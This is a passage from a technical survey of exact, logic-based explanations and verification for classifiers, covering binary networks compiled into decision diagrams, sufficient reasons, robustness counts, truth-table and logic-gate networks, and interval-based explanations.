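For most functions, allowing errors shortens the list very little. Blais and Tan prove that, for a fixed share of errors, every function has an approximate list of at most about 2^n/log n terms, and almost every function needs at least about 2^n/n. Parity, the hardest function to describe exactly, is thus exponentially easier to approximate than a random function. Even a list with mistakes can be short for a trained classifier only because of some regularity in that classifier, such as the few heavy weights of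 the digit and voting units.

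## A small binary image network compiled into a decision diagram

The majority function has a small decision diagram even though its covers are very long, and the same might be true of a network built from threshold units. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) tested this by taking networks that tell two handwritten digits apart and converting each into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every possible image.

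The images are 16 × 16 pixels, each black or white. The networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small unit at many positions in the image. A unit with a 3 × 3 window moves across the image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 × 7 grid of outputs. A second unit, with a 2 × 2 window, moves across that grid, also in steps of two, and produces a 3 × 3 grid. A final unit combines those nine values into the answer. Every unit applies a threshold and outputs 0 or 1. Threshold units are hard to train because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so Shi and colleagues trained the networks with a smooth curve in place of the threshold and put the threshold in afterwards.

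This layout makes the network much easier to compile. No unit has more than nine inputs, and each of the nine values in the last grid depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the image. Neighbouring patches share only one row or column of pixels. Together the nine patches cover 13 × 13 pixels, so at most 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the answer.

### Two stages of compilation

The first stage turns each unit into its own small diagram. One example in the paper is a unit that outputs 1 when 1.15a + 0.95b − 1.05c ≥ 0.52. It computes the same function as 3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 1, the worked example from the start, so the two units have the same diagram even though their weights differ. For a unit with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the diagram may need on the order of 2^(n/2) tests, which is manageable when n is nine.

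Connecting these diagrams in the same way as the units gives an exact Boolean circuit for the whole network, but the circuit is still hard to analyse. Some pixels feed several units, so a program cannot analyse each part separately and then combine the results. For example, two units might each output 1 on some images but never on the same image.

The second stage rebuilds the circuit so that we can treat its parts separately. Parts joined by "and" must have no features in common, and parts joined by "or" must never be true together. We can write the three-input unit this way as "c is off and at least one of a and b is on, or c is on and so are a and b". c is off for half of all inputs and on for the other half. At least one of a and b is on in three quarters of cases, and both are on in one quarter. The two rules let us multiply these fractions across "and" and add them across "or", so the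 unit outputs 1 on ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½ of its inputs, which matches the table of eight inputs.

Shi and colleagues used a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which has both properties. An SDD generalises the ordinary decision diagram by branching on conditions about a group of features instead of on one feature at a time, and for some functions it is exponentially smaller. Their program starts at the pixels and works up through the circuit, combining diagrams as it goes. Each combination takes time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, but a long series of them can make the diagram grow exponentially, so compilation may fail even for a small network.

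It did succeed here. The network for 0 against 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

### Questions the diagram makes easy

Given the diagram, a program can count the images that get each answer in time proportional to the diagram's size. It can check whether a term guarantees an answer in about the same time, so it can quickly find a sufficient reason for an image by dropping pixels one at a time. The shortest sufficient reason may still be hard to find, but Shi and colleagues found it for the images they show.

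The program can also find the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the answer, which Shi and colleagues call the robustness of the decision. On an ordinary decision diagram, it works backwards from the final answers. At each test, it counts the flips needed along each branch, adding one for the branch that doesn't match the image, and keeps the smaller count. In the three-input example, the input (1, 1, 0) has a robustness of 2, because no single flip changes its answer but two flips can.

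They also averaged robustness over all 2^256 images. The program takes a decision region and keeps only the images that stay inside it whichever single pixel we flip. It repeats this on each smaller region, counting the images that drop out in each round. The calculation can grow very large because each round combines diagrams for every pixel, but it finished on two networks that distinguish 1 from 2. These networks have the same layout but started training from different random numbers.

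| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Edges in the diagram | 3,653 | 440 |
| Mean robustness, all possible images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |
| Mean robustness, test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |

The two networks' accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point, while their mean robustness over all images differs by a factor of three, so Shi and colleagues prefer Network 1. But the robustness gap is much smaller on the test images, and flipping a single pixel changes Network 2's answer for some digits it classifies correctly.

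The mean robustness of 11.77 also partly reflects how the network treats random noise. By a theorem of Harper's, if a function gives each answer to half of all inputs, its mean robustness cannot exceed that of a majority vote, which is about 7 for 256 pixels. Network 1 exceeds this limit, and the same theorem implies that it gives one answer to at least about 90% of all images. Most random images are therefore deep inside one decision region, and real digits are much closer to the boundary.

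### How many digits the weights keep

The convolutional networks had small units, so Shi and colleagues could compile them exactly. They separately tested a single unit that takes all 256 pixels as input, to see how the precision of its weights affects the size of its decision diagram.

When the weights are integers and the diagram keeps a running total, its size is at most proportional to the number of features times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For decimal weights, one first multiplies them by a power of ten and drops any remaining decimals. Each extra digit kept makes the integers, and therefore the size limit, ten times as large.

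The measured diagram sizes did grow exponentially with the number of digits of precision. Shi and colleagues trained ten units to distinguish images of 0 from images of 1, each from a different random starting point. The units averaged about 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five, all ten compilations ran out of memory. The pattern was similar over all 45 pairs of the digits 0 to 9.

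Compilation therefore fails at a precision that the task doesn't need. But rounding the weights produces a different classifier, since an image whose sum is close to the threshold may move to the other side of it. Anything proved from the diagram holds for the rounded unit, so the guarantee applies only if the rounded unit is the one in use.

### Three pixels that guarantee a "0"

For one correctly classified image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. If these three are white, the network classifies the image as 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The proof covers all 2^256 possible images, an eighth of which have these three pixels white.

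This is an unusually short and general statement about a neural network, but it is an absurd description of a zero. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels white and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still answered "0". They also kept the pixels in the sufficient reason for a 1, which has three black patches at the sides and two white pixels in the centre, and filled in the rest to look like a 0. The network still answered "1". They conclude that the network has learned which pixels separate the two sets of training images, not what distinguishes the digits as concepts.

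The term shows a simple way to fool the network, which its 98.74% accuracy doesn't reveal. The term is much less useful for explaining why the network is usually right. For that, we would want to know how many of the real zeros have these three pixels white, which the paper doesn't report.

The short reason also implies that every image this network classifies as "1" is at most three pixel flips from being classified as "0", though the paper does not draw this consequence. Making the three pixels white is enough to change the answer. In general, if an answer has an implicant with k conditions, changing at most k features of any input can produce that answer. A network whose answers are hard to overturn therefore cannot have short sufficient reasons for both answers.

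### Is a 203-node diagram a summary?

This argument also works in reverse for the two networks that distinguish 1 from 2. Some image needs 27 flips before Network 1 changes its answer. Every implicant for the opposite answer must then have at least 27 conditions, since satisfying a shorter one would change the answer in fewer flips. An implicant with 27 conditions covers one in 134 million images. If the decision region for that answer contains at least 1% of all images, covering it takes more than a million implicants.

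For Network 2 the corresponding minimum is 13 conditions. If the region holds a tenth of all images, its cover has at least 820 terms, and probably many more because this calculation assumes no two terms overlap. The diagram for the whole network has only 203 nodes because its routes share branches.

A diagram with 203 nodes would fit on a few pages, but I doubt anyone could read it like a list of rules. To predict the answer for an image, a reader would have to trace the image through the diagram, and few of the nodes are likely to mean anything on their own. An alternative is to list the sufficient reasons for a decision, but there may be too many for this to be practical. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) suggests deriving a second diagram that represents all the reasons for one decision, and querying that.

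The diagram is therefore better treated as a checkable object from which a program can produce summaries, some of which are easy to read. For the 0-against-1 network, Shi and colleagues mapped which pixels can push the answer only towards "1", which only towards "0", and which do nothing. Most pixels push in one direction only. A block of pixels near the middle has no effect because it feeds only one of the nine values in the last grid, and the answer never depends on that value. The map fits on a 16 × 16 grid and is provably correct, but it isn't enough to work out the network's answers.

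### Guarantees for inputs that can occur

One response to the three-pixel term is that a guarantee should not have to cover images that never occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, assume we know which inputs are possible and treat the classifier's answer on all others as undefined. A term then only has to guarantee the answer on possible inputs. To find such terms, one replaces the classifier with the function "if the input is possible, the answer is yes" and computes that function's prime implicants with existing tools.

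In one example, a company shortlists students according to the courses they took. For a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but neither of the other two courses, the only sufficient reason for the decision is that the student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. But the university requires probability before artificial intelligence, so it is enough that the student took artificial intelligence but not logic.

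Gorji and Rubin prove that taking constraints into account never makes the shortest reason longer. It can, though, increase the number of reasons. For one finished game of noughts and crosses, a decision tree had 8 sufficient reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to take turns. In a model of head injuries, the reason for one patient had four conditions without constraints and three with them. But when Gorji and Rubin counted every impossible input as a "no", the reason had to specify every category of every categorical feature.

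This approach needs a formula that specifies which inputs are possible. Course rules supply one, but nobody has such a formula for pictures of digits. Even if we had one, it could only leave the three-pixel term unchanged or shorten it, because a term that guarantees the answer on all images also guarantees it on any subset of them. If the formula excluded the fooling images, the guarantee would no longer cover them, which is risky when someone may construct such images on purpose.

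Cooper and Amgoud (2022), in *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, point out another problem with constraints. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone who has a bachelor's degree, and everyone with a master's degree also has a bachelor's. "Has a master's degree" then counts as a sufficient reason, although the classifier ignores that feature. They propose discarding any reason whose possible inputs are a proper subset of another reason's, which leaves only "has a bachelor's degree". This makes testing a reason harder, moving the problem from co-NP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ, the class we met with shortest implicants.

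They also consider a much faster version, which treats the examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs. Testing a reason then takes time polynomial in the number of examples and features, and requires no formula. But the reasons can contradict each other. For example, we might learn from a dataset with mice and eagles that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and that an eagle is not one because it lays eggs. These reasons conflict for a platypus, which does both. Reasons proved over all possible inputs cannot conflict in this way.

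### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Another response is to weight inputs by how likely they are and accept some exceptions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did this in 2018 with a method called Anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the classifier very probably gives the same answer when the features left free are drawn from a chosen distribution. According to Gorji and Rubin, the method also looks for anchors with high coverage, which is the probability that the anchor applies to a randomly drawn input.

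Anchors has a large practical advantage over exact methods because it only runs the classifier on samples and never compiles it. It can therefore handle networks far beyond the reach of those methods. Darwiche treats anchors as approximations of sufficient reasons. An anchor may lack conditions that a guarantee would need, or include superfluous ones.

The method gives up the proof and doesn't show where the exceptions are. The result also depends heavily on the distribution used to fill in the free pixels. Network 1 gives one of its answers to about 90% of all images or more, so if we filled in the free pixels at random, the empty term, which has no conditions, would already be about 90% reliable for that answer. With realistic digits, a few fixed pixels might be 99% reliable, as much because of how people write digits as because of the network.

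With a compiled diagram, we could make the same idea exact by assigning each pixel its own probability of being white. A weighted count would then give the probability that a term leads to the answer. This treats the pixels as independent, which they are not in real digits. Darwiche describes related diagrams that store a distribution learned from data, and these could supply better weights, but we would still have to compile the network first.

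### Compilation in 2025 and 2026

Darwiche wrote in 2020 that compilers were the bottleneck, and this still seems right. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. According to *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026), almost all Boolean functions, including some with very short formulas, need exponentially large ordered decision diagrams. More permissive kinds of diagram help to some extent. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that the compiler d4 can handle the rules of 6 × 6 Sudoku, which no SDD compiler can, but not those of the usual 9 × 9 puzzle. Its diagrams are also harder to combine with others.

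In a January 2026 workshop paper, *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon measured how long it took to compile networks with ten hidden units, each of which reads every input.

| Inputs | Average compilation time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 seconds |
| 10 | 0.18 seconds |
| 15 | 3.54 seconds |
| 20 | 102.5 seconds |
| 25 | 2,693 seconds |

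The last two steps each multiplied the time by more than 25, and at that rate a network with 30 inputs would take most of a day. These times come from one compiler and aren't the best the field can do. Still, the 2020 networks had 256 pixels, and I think their small windows explain most of the difference. When every hidden unit is connected to every input, the compiler has far fewer chances to treat parts of the network separately.

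Brassart and Simon compile only part of the model. They train small networks alongside a large one, and the combined model outputs "yes" whenever any of them does. The small networks are easy to compile, so a program can analyse every "yes" that comes from one of them. With one small network, this covered between 75% and 94% of the combined model's "yes" predictions on real data from four tabular datasets. The coverage applies only to "yes" outputs, and the large network can't override a small network's wrong "yes". Like training a network specifically to yield rules, this method changes the classifier instead of describing an existing one.

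A faithful translation can also be long. *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) translates a binary network into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as a computation proceeds. This lets an engineer see which unit caused an answer to change. The example network has two inputs and two hidden units, and it outputs yes when exactly one input is on. A cover for this function has two terms, while the Petri net has 66 places and 60 transitions. Chan and colleagues say that dedicated verifiers are better suited to checking larger networks.

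Much of the recent work avoids compilation and has a solver answer one question at a time. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) uses solvers this way to find sufficient reasons made of pixels for networks whose units communicate in pulses. For counting, Yang, Tan and colleagues built a solver that handles threshold units without first translating them into long formulas (*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, 2025). They tested it on 960 questions about how many inputs close to a given one get a different answer. An exact counter finished 424 of them.

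Yang and colleagues built an approximate counter. It adds random conditions that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half until few enough remain to list, then doubles that number once for each condition added. It also writes a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check to confirm that the counter carried out this procedure correctly. At the settings they used, a count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained certified counts for 827 of the 960 questions, or 86%, and while developing the certificates they found a bug in their own solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed. Each new question needs a new run of the counter, whereas a compiled diagram can be reused for any number of questions.

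## Networks trained so that their rules are the model

Compiling a finished network works only if the network's structure happens to allow it. Another approach is to build the network, before training, from parts small enough that each is certain to have an exact formula afterwards. The formulas are then the classifier, so nobody has to prove that a separate list of rules agrees with it.

### Filters with a full truth table

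In *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to filters, the small repeated units of convolutional networks. In their design, Truth Table Net, each filter has at most 16 binary inputs and a binary output. Its weights are ordinary real numbers, so standard training methods work. After training, a program runs the filter on every possible input, at most 2^16 = 65,536 of them, and records the outputs in a truth table. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a refinement of Quine's merging routine, then turns the table into a short formula. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues (2024) report that listing the table takes less than a millisecond, and that the formula is the shortest of its kind for filters with up to 12 inputs.

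One of their filters has four binary inputs, x0 to x3, with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. If x0 is 1, the sum is at least 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the output is always 1. The other eight input combinations have x0 = 0.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
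| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The paper misprints three of these sums, but its outputs are right. The two rows with output 1 differ only in x1, so they merge into "x2 and not x3". The whole filter is therefore "x0 or (x2 and not x3)", and x1 never affects the output, although it has a weight.

The formula becomes a rule when the filter is applied to particular features. In one example, the four inputs at one position are "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in France", and the rule is "went to university, or born in the US and not born in France". The last condition is superfluous because nobody is born in both countries. In later work the group marks such impossible rows as "don't care", and the algorithm gives them whichever output makes the formula shorter. Gorji and Rubin's treatment of impossible inputs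 has the same effect and is easy to apply here because the table is small.

This filter is a single threshold unit, so the greedy method could have found its terms without a table. The table becomes useful when a filter has several layers. Another filter in the 2024 paper has two layers and 20 weights, and it outputs 1 on only one of its 16 possible inputs, which is hard to see from the weights but easy to see in a table.

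### Rules that vote

The last layer of a Truth Table Net adds up the filters' outputs, usually with weights, and compares the totals for the possible answers. A satisfied rule therefore contributes to these totals but need not guarantee the answer.

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) shows a four-rule model for Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The first rule, on education and investments, adds 1 or nothing. The second, mainly on marriage, adds or subtracts 1. The third, on birthplace, and the fourth, on investments, working hours and education, each subtract 1 or nothing. The model answers "yes" if the total is positive, which happens exactly when the second rule adds 1 and at least two of these hold: the first adds 1, the third subtracts nothing, the fourth subtracts nothing.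 No single rule can guarantee a "yes". To get a cover, we would have to substitute the rules' own formulas into this combination.

Four votes are manageable, but 13 rules can have up to 1,716 minimal combinations of outcomes that guarantee an answer. This is the maximum number of prime implicants for a threshold unit with 13 inputs. Each combination must still be expanded into conditions on the features.

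### What the rules cost in accuracy and length

The 2023 paper compares large models, whose votes have real-valued weights, with ordinary neural networks by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The paper also reports accuracy and size after simplification, both for the large models and for small ones with equal votes. Size is the total length of all the rules in a model. The table includes the Adult, Compas (reoffending) and HELOC (repayment of home-equity credit) datasets.

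| | Compas | Adult | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, large model before simplification | 0.742 | 0.906 | 0.800 |
| AUC, ordinary network | 0.732 | 0.902 | 0.800 |
| Large model: accuracy | 68.7% | 85.1% | 73.3% |
| Large model: rules | 42 | 288 | 807 |
| Large model: total size | 4,893 | 22,896 | 103,763 |
| Small model: accuracy | 66.4% | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| Small model: rules | 13 | 130 | 82 |
| Small model: total size | 155 | 673 | 574 |

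On these datasets, the large models match ordinary networks in accuracy. On a fourth, where the task is to sort diabetes patients into several classes, the rules were 58.4% accurate and the ordinary network 60.3%. But the large models are far too long to read, and the small ones, whose rules have an average size of about 5 to 12, are 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate. A different rule learner, a generalized linear rule model, reached 85.2% accuracy on Adult with 16 rules and a total size of 23. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the generalized linear rule model offers the better trade-off, but they could not get it to work on genetic data with more than 20,000 features, where their own method produced between 1,000 and 9,500 rules.

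Part of the simplification also changes the classifier by merging filters whose truth tables nearly agree. Together with the "don't care" step, this merging lowered accuracy on Adult by 0.4 points. The final rules describe the simplified model exactly, so that is the model to use.

Image networks need much larger formulas. On MNIST, a Truth Table Net was 98.32% accurate, compared with 98.40% for an ordinary network. The Truth Table Net needed 188,000 logic gates for its filters and about 2.9 million more for its last layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a version with 565,000 gates was 50.1% accurate and one with 189 million gates was 70.75% accurate. A binary network in the same comparison reached 91%.

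These networks are quick to verify, however. For each image, Benamira and colleagues checked whether changing each pixel by at most a small amount could alter the network's answer. A general-purpose logic solver took 0.06 seconds on average for MNIST and 0.14 for CIFAR-10, and never timed out. α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, took 96 and 175 seconds on ordinary networks and timed out on 13% and 27% of the checks. The two tools ran on different networks, so much of the difference in speed comes from choosing a network that is easier to verify.

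That choice reduces accuracy only slightly on digits. One network classified 98.33% of test images correctly and was provably stable and correct on 95.12% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On CIFAR-10, with changes of only 2/255, the corresponding figures were 49.23% and 32.32%. Fast proofs are of limited use there because the network misclassifies about half the images.

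### Rules found by integer programming

A network's structure can also be a cover, so no votes are needed. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) uses one layer of "and" units followed by a single "or" unit. Each "and" unit is a term, and satisfying any one term guarantees a "yes".

Training uses a yes/no variable for whether each condition goes into each term. A solver sets these variables to minimise the number of misclassified training examples plus a small penalty for each condition used. If the solver finds the optimum, every term that can be satisfied is a prime implicant. If one were not, dropping one of its conditions would lower the penalty without changing any answer. But solvers often stop at a time limit, and the terms may then have superfluous conditions.

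On nine public datasets with between 17 and 116 yes/no features, the method averaged 98.97% accuracy, compared with 97.54% for the best competing rule or tree learner. Pammer and colleagues did not test an ordinary network, and they report accuracies but not the number or length of the rules. Several of the datasets also suit the method unusually well. In the noughts-and-crosses data, for example, the task is to predict whether one player has won, which eight terms with three conditions each describe exactly.

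The main drawback is the computation required. Time limits ranged from 30 seconds to two hours on these small datasets. On Adult, with more than 48,000 people and 130 yes/no features, the solver's accuracy was still 76.07% after 15 minutes, the same as always answering "no", and reached 80.28% after two hours. Starting from the rules of RIPPER, a fast older method, raised accuracy to 85.17%. Removing 70% of the conditions that RIPPER had not used gave 85.52%, slightly above the 288-rule Truth Table Net, although the two papers prepared the data differently.

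### Łukasiewicz networks

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks in which each unit can correspond to one logical connective. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is x + y − 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and "x or y" is x + y (or 1 if that is greater than 1). Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

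We can read a formula off a unit if every input it uses has weight 1 or −1 and the bias has one of two values. With p positive and n negative weights, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an "and" of its inputs, and a bias of n makes it an "or", with the inputs of weight −1 negated. For example, a + b − c with a bias of −1 is "a and b and not c", and with a bias of 1 it is "a or b or not c". With a bias of 0 and yes/no inputs, the unit outputs 1 when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" hold, which is the function from the first worked example. Whole-number weights alone are therefore not enough to make a unit an "and" or an "or". If a unit fails the condition, Leandro's program splits it into two-input units and keeps the closest formula it finds, which may be only approximate.

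Leandro tested three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs each. Only one of the resulting formulas was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, and has the form "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour". The formula was 97.2% accurate, but the method that found it averaged 71.4% over its ten runs. Leandro attributes the formula's remaining errors to noise in the labels. The task's published definition suggests another cause, because it includes a second rule, for robots with a green jacket and a sword, which the formula omits. Of the 432 test cases, 12 (2.8%) satisfy only that rule.

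Elsewhere the loss in accuracy was large. No method averaged above 67% on the mushroom data or above 60% on MONK-1, while Pammer and colleagues' rule networks scored 100% on both. Leandro presents a readable formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy. This conflicts with the paper's results table, where the training method that supposedly produced the formula scored 60.0% in all ten runs.

### Networks of learned logic gates

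The smallest useful part for a network is a gate with two yes/no inputs. There are only 16 such gates, including "and", "or" and "exclusive or". *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) makes networks of these gates trainable by having each unit compute a weighted mixture of all 16. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the most weight. In the comparison by Benamira and colleagues, such networks reached 98.47% on MNIST with 384,000 gates but no more than 62.14% on CIFAR-10.

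*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) proves that trainable circuits of two-input gates can compute every Boolean function if they have enough gates, so in principle they can handle any task with yes/no inputs. In ordinary networks trained to complete truth tables, by contrast, roughly 80% of the units computed no Boolean gate.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, proved statements about logic gate networks that hold for every input. One was a fairness property, which requires the network to give the same answer for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, whenever its confidence in its answer for the first person exceeds a given threshold. To check this, the researchers wrote two copies of the network as one logical formula and used a solver to search for a pair of people that violated the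 property. They looked for the lowest threshold at which no such pair exists.

The tests used five tabular datasets and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Every fairness search finished within eight hours except on German Credit, where the search timed out for almost all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For one of the largest Compas networks, each query took less than ten seconds. Enlarging the output layer slowed the solver much more than enlarging earlier layers did. The answer depends on how many output gates are on for each class, so this slowdown again comes from counting votes.

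Kresse and colleagues did not compare their times with those for ordinary networks because they could not reproduce the times reported for the closest earlier verifier. Another earlier study tested ordinary networks of similar accuracy for fairness at every confidence level, and each check ended in a counterexample or a timeout.

Some of the guarantees also cover no inputs. In a related test, the solver searched for pairs of people whose numerical features differed slightly but who got different answers. On the Adult dataset, when features could differ by four or five steps, it found a safe confidence threshold, but no possible input reached it.

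### Cutting real values into yes/no features

Most of these methods need yes/no inputs, so they first use thresholds to divide features such as age, income and pixel brightness into intervals. With age thresholds of 20, 30 and 40, a 37-year-old becomes "yes, yes, no". Kresse and colleagues chose the intervals before training, using at most 20 per feature and only 5 on German Credit. Pammer and colleagues also chose theirs before training, while the 2023 Truth Table Net learns its thresholds during training.

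A rule such as "over 34" is still exactly true of the resulting classifier for every real age. The approximation limits what the classifier can represent, because it must treat everyone in the same interval alike. This may have little effect on performance; Pammer and colleagues report that rule and tree learners did about equally well on the original data. But using intervals changes what a "small difference" between two people means. In Kresse and colleagues' test, one step may be a negligible change that crosses a threshold, or it may span most of the width of two intervals.

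For photographs, the encoding that produces the yes/no features can contain much of the model. Two versions of Truth Table Net have an ordinary real-valued convolutional layer before their first truth table: a CIFAR-10 version with 16 inputs per filter, which reached 86.0% accuracy, and the ImageNet version, which reached 41.6%. Their formulas are exact, but a reader would first have to interpret the yes/no features, which are thresholded weighted sums of pixels. Łukasiewicz networks accept any value from 0 to 1, so they don't need to threshold their inputs, but their formulas then require arithmetic. For example, combining two half-true statements with "and" gives 0.

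### Short formulas that grow when combined

The other limit is that the number of terms can grow very quickly when one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. An "exclusive or" gate has the cover "a and not b, or b and not a". A tree of these gates, with pairs of features at the bottom, computes parity. With four features, the top gate outputs 1 when one pair is odd and the other is even. Each pair has two terms for "odd" and two for "even", so each of the two cases gives 2 × 2 = 4 terms, for a total of 8. Each further layer squares the number of terms and then doubles the result.

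| Features | Gates | Terms in the gates' own covers, added up | Terms in the overall cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 14 | 128 |
| 16 | 15 | 30 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 31 | 62 | 2,147,483,648 |

Simplification can't shorten the covers in the last column, because parity has no shorter ones. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) builds each filter as a complete binary tree of two-input gates, which can be "exclusive or" gates, so training could in principle produce this structure. Truth Table Net's limit of 16 inputs per filter doesn't prevent the growth. Sixteen copies of a 16-input parity filter, feeding into one more, compute the parity of 256 features, whose cover has 2^255 terms.

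The circuit stays short because, like a decision diagram, it reuses intermediate results. Training can find such compact circuits: in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), a learned circuit for multiplication had nine units, one more than the proven minimum for comparable gates. Solvers work on the circuit directly, using one variable per gate, and never write out the cover. So a particular question about such a network can be quick to check even when its decision regions have no readable cover.

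## Real-valued inputs: boxes, thresholds and rounding

Most networks trained to yield rules first convert numbers such as ages, incomes and pixel brightnesses into yes/no features. Most other classifiers use these numbers directly, so a term that fixes features at particular values covers almost no inputs.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The possible inputs fill a unit square, so coverage over all possible inputs means area. If x were a yes/no feature, fixing it would keep half the inputs. Fixing x = 0.3 keeps a vertical line, which has no area, and fixing y = 0.6 as well keeps a single point. A million lines still have no area, so no finite list of such terms covers any part of the square. (Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the real share isn't quite zero. The common 32-bit format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, and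 fixing x keeps one of them.)

### Widening values into ranges

The obvious fix is to let each condition allow a range of values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, point out that a height of exactly 1.825 m is a less informative reason than a height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m. Their method starts from an ordinary sufficient reason and widens each value as far as it can without losing the guarantee. A number becomes an interval, and a categorical value, such as a car's colour, becomes a set of values. The result is called an inflated sufficient reason.

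Their running example turns four marks, each from 0 to 10, into a grade. The score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional research project. A score of 9 or more earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a score of 8 and a B. "Quiz = 5 and project = 8" is a sufficient reason for the B, because the weighted sum can't exceed 8.5 with that quiz mark and the project mark keeps the score at 8 or above.

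To widen the quiz mark, the program raises it in steps of 0.2, with the exam and homework marks set to 10, the values most likely to turn the B into an A. The weighted sum is then 7 + 0.3 × quiz. At 6.6 it is 8.98, still a B, and at 6.8 it is 9.04, an A, so the upper limit is 6.6. The lower limit is 0, because the project mark keeps the grade from falling below B. (One passage in the paper gives 3.4, which contradicts its own calculation.) The same search widens the project mark to a range of 7 to 8.8. The inflated reason covers 0.66 × 0.18, or about 12%, of all possible combinations of marks, while the original reason covered none.

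The step size reduces coverage somewhat. The true limits are a quiz mark below 6⅔ and a project mark below 9, and a box that reaches them covers 13.3%. Smaller steps get closer to these limits but need more solver calls, though a binary search reduces the number. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces the steps with an optimisation problem, in which the solver looks for the limit under the constraint that the classifier's answer changes.

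The box also depends on the order in which features are widened. Suppose a classifier on the unit square outputs "yes" when x + y ≥ 1, and the input is (0.8, 0.8). Neither value alone guarantees a "yes", so the sufficient reason fixes both. If we widen x first, its lower bound can fall to 0.2, but then y's lower bound must stay at 0.8. This box covers 16% of the square, and widening y first gives its mirror image. The box with x ≥ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.5 also contains the input and covers 25%, but a method that widens one feature as far as possible before widening the next never finds it.

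In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) define nearly the same thing for features with finitely many values. In their example, two classifiers both judge that Susan, who is over 55, overweight and has blood type A, is susceptible to a disease. Both have the same ordinary sufficient reasons, which are her age with her blood type and her age with her weight. When we allow sets of values, the reasons differ. The blood types that suffice with her age are A and B in the first classifier, and A and O in the second. The second classifier would also give the same answer if her weight were normal.

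Ji and Darwiche define a general sufficient reason as a term that the input satisfies, that guarantees the answer, and that loses the guarantee if we allow any further value. They also require that no other such term use only some of its features. This second condition matters only when a feature has more than two values. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for everyone with type A, and for people with type B if they are overweight. An overweight person with type A satisfies "type A or B, and overweight", which we can't widen without losing the guarantee. But type A is enough by itself, so Ji and Darwiche leave the longer term out of the explanation. A cover of the region still needs the longer term for overweight people with type B.

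### Trees have finitely many cells

Intervals describe some classifiers exactly. A decision tree compares features with a finite number of thresholds. Two values of a feature between the same neighbouring thresholds give the same result in every test, so replacing one with the other does not change the tree's output. The same is true of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several trees.

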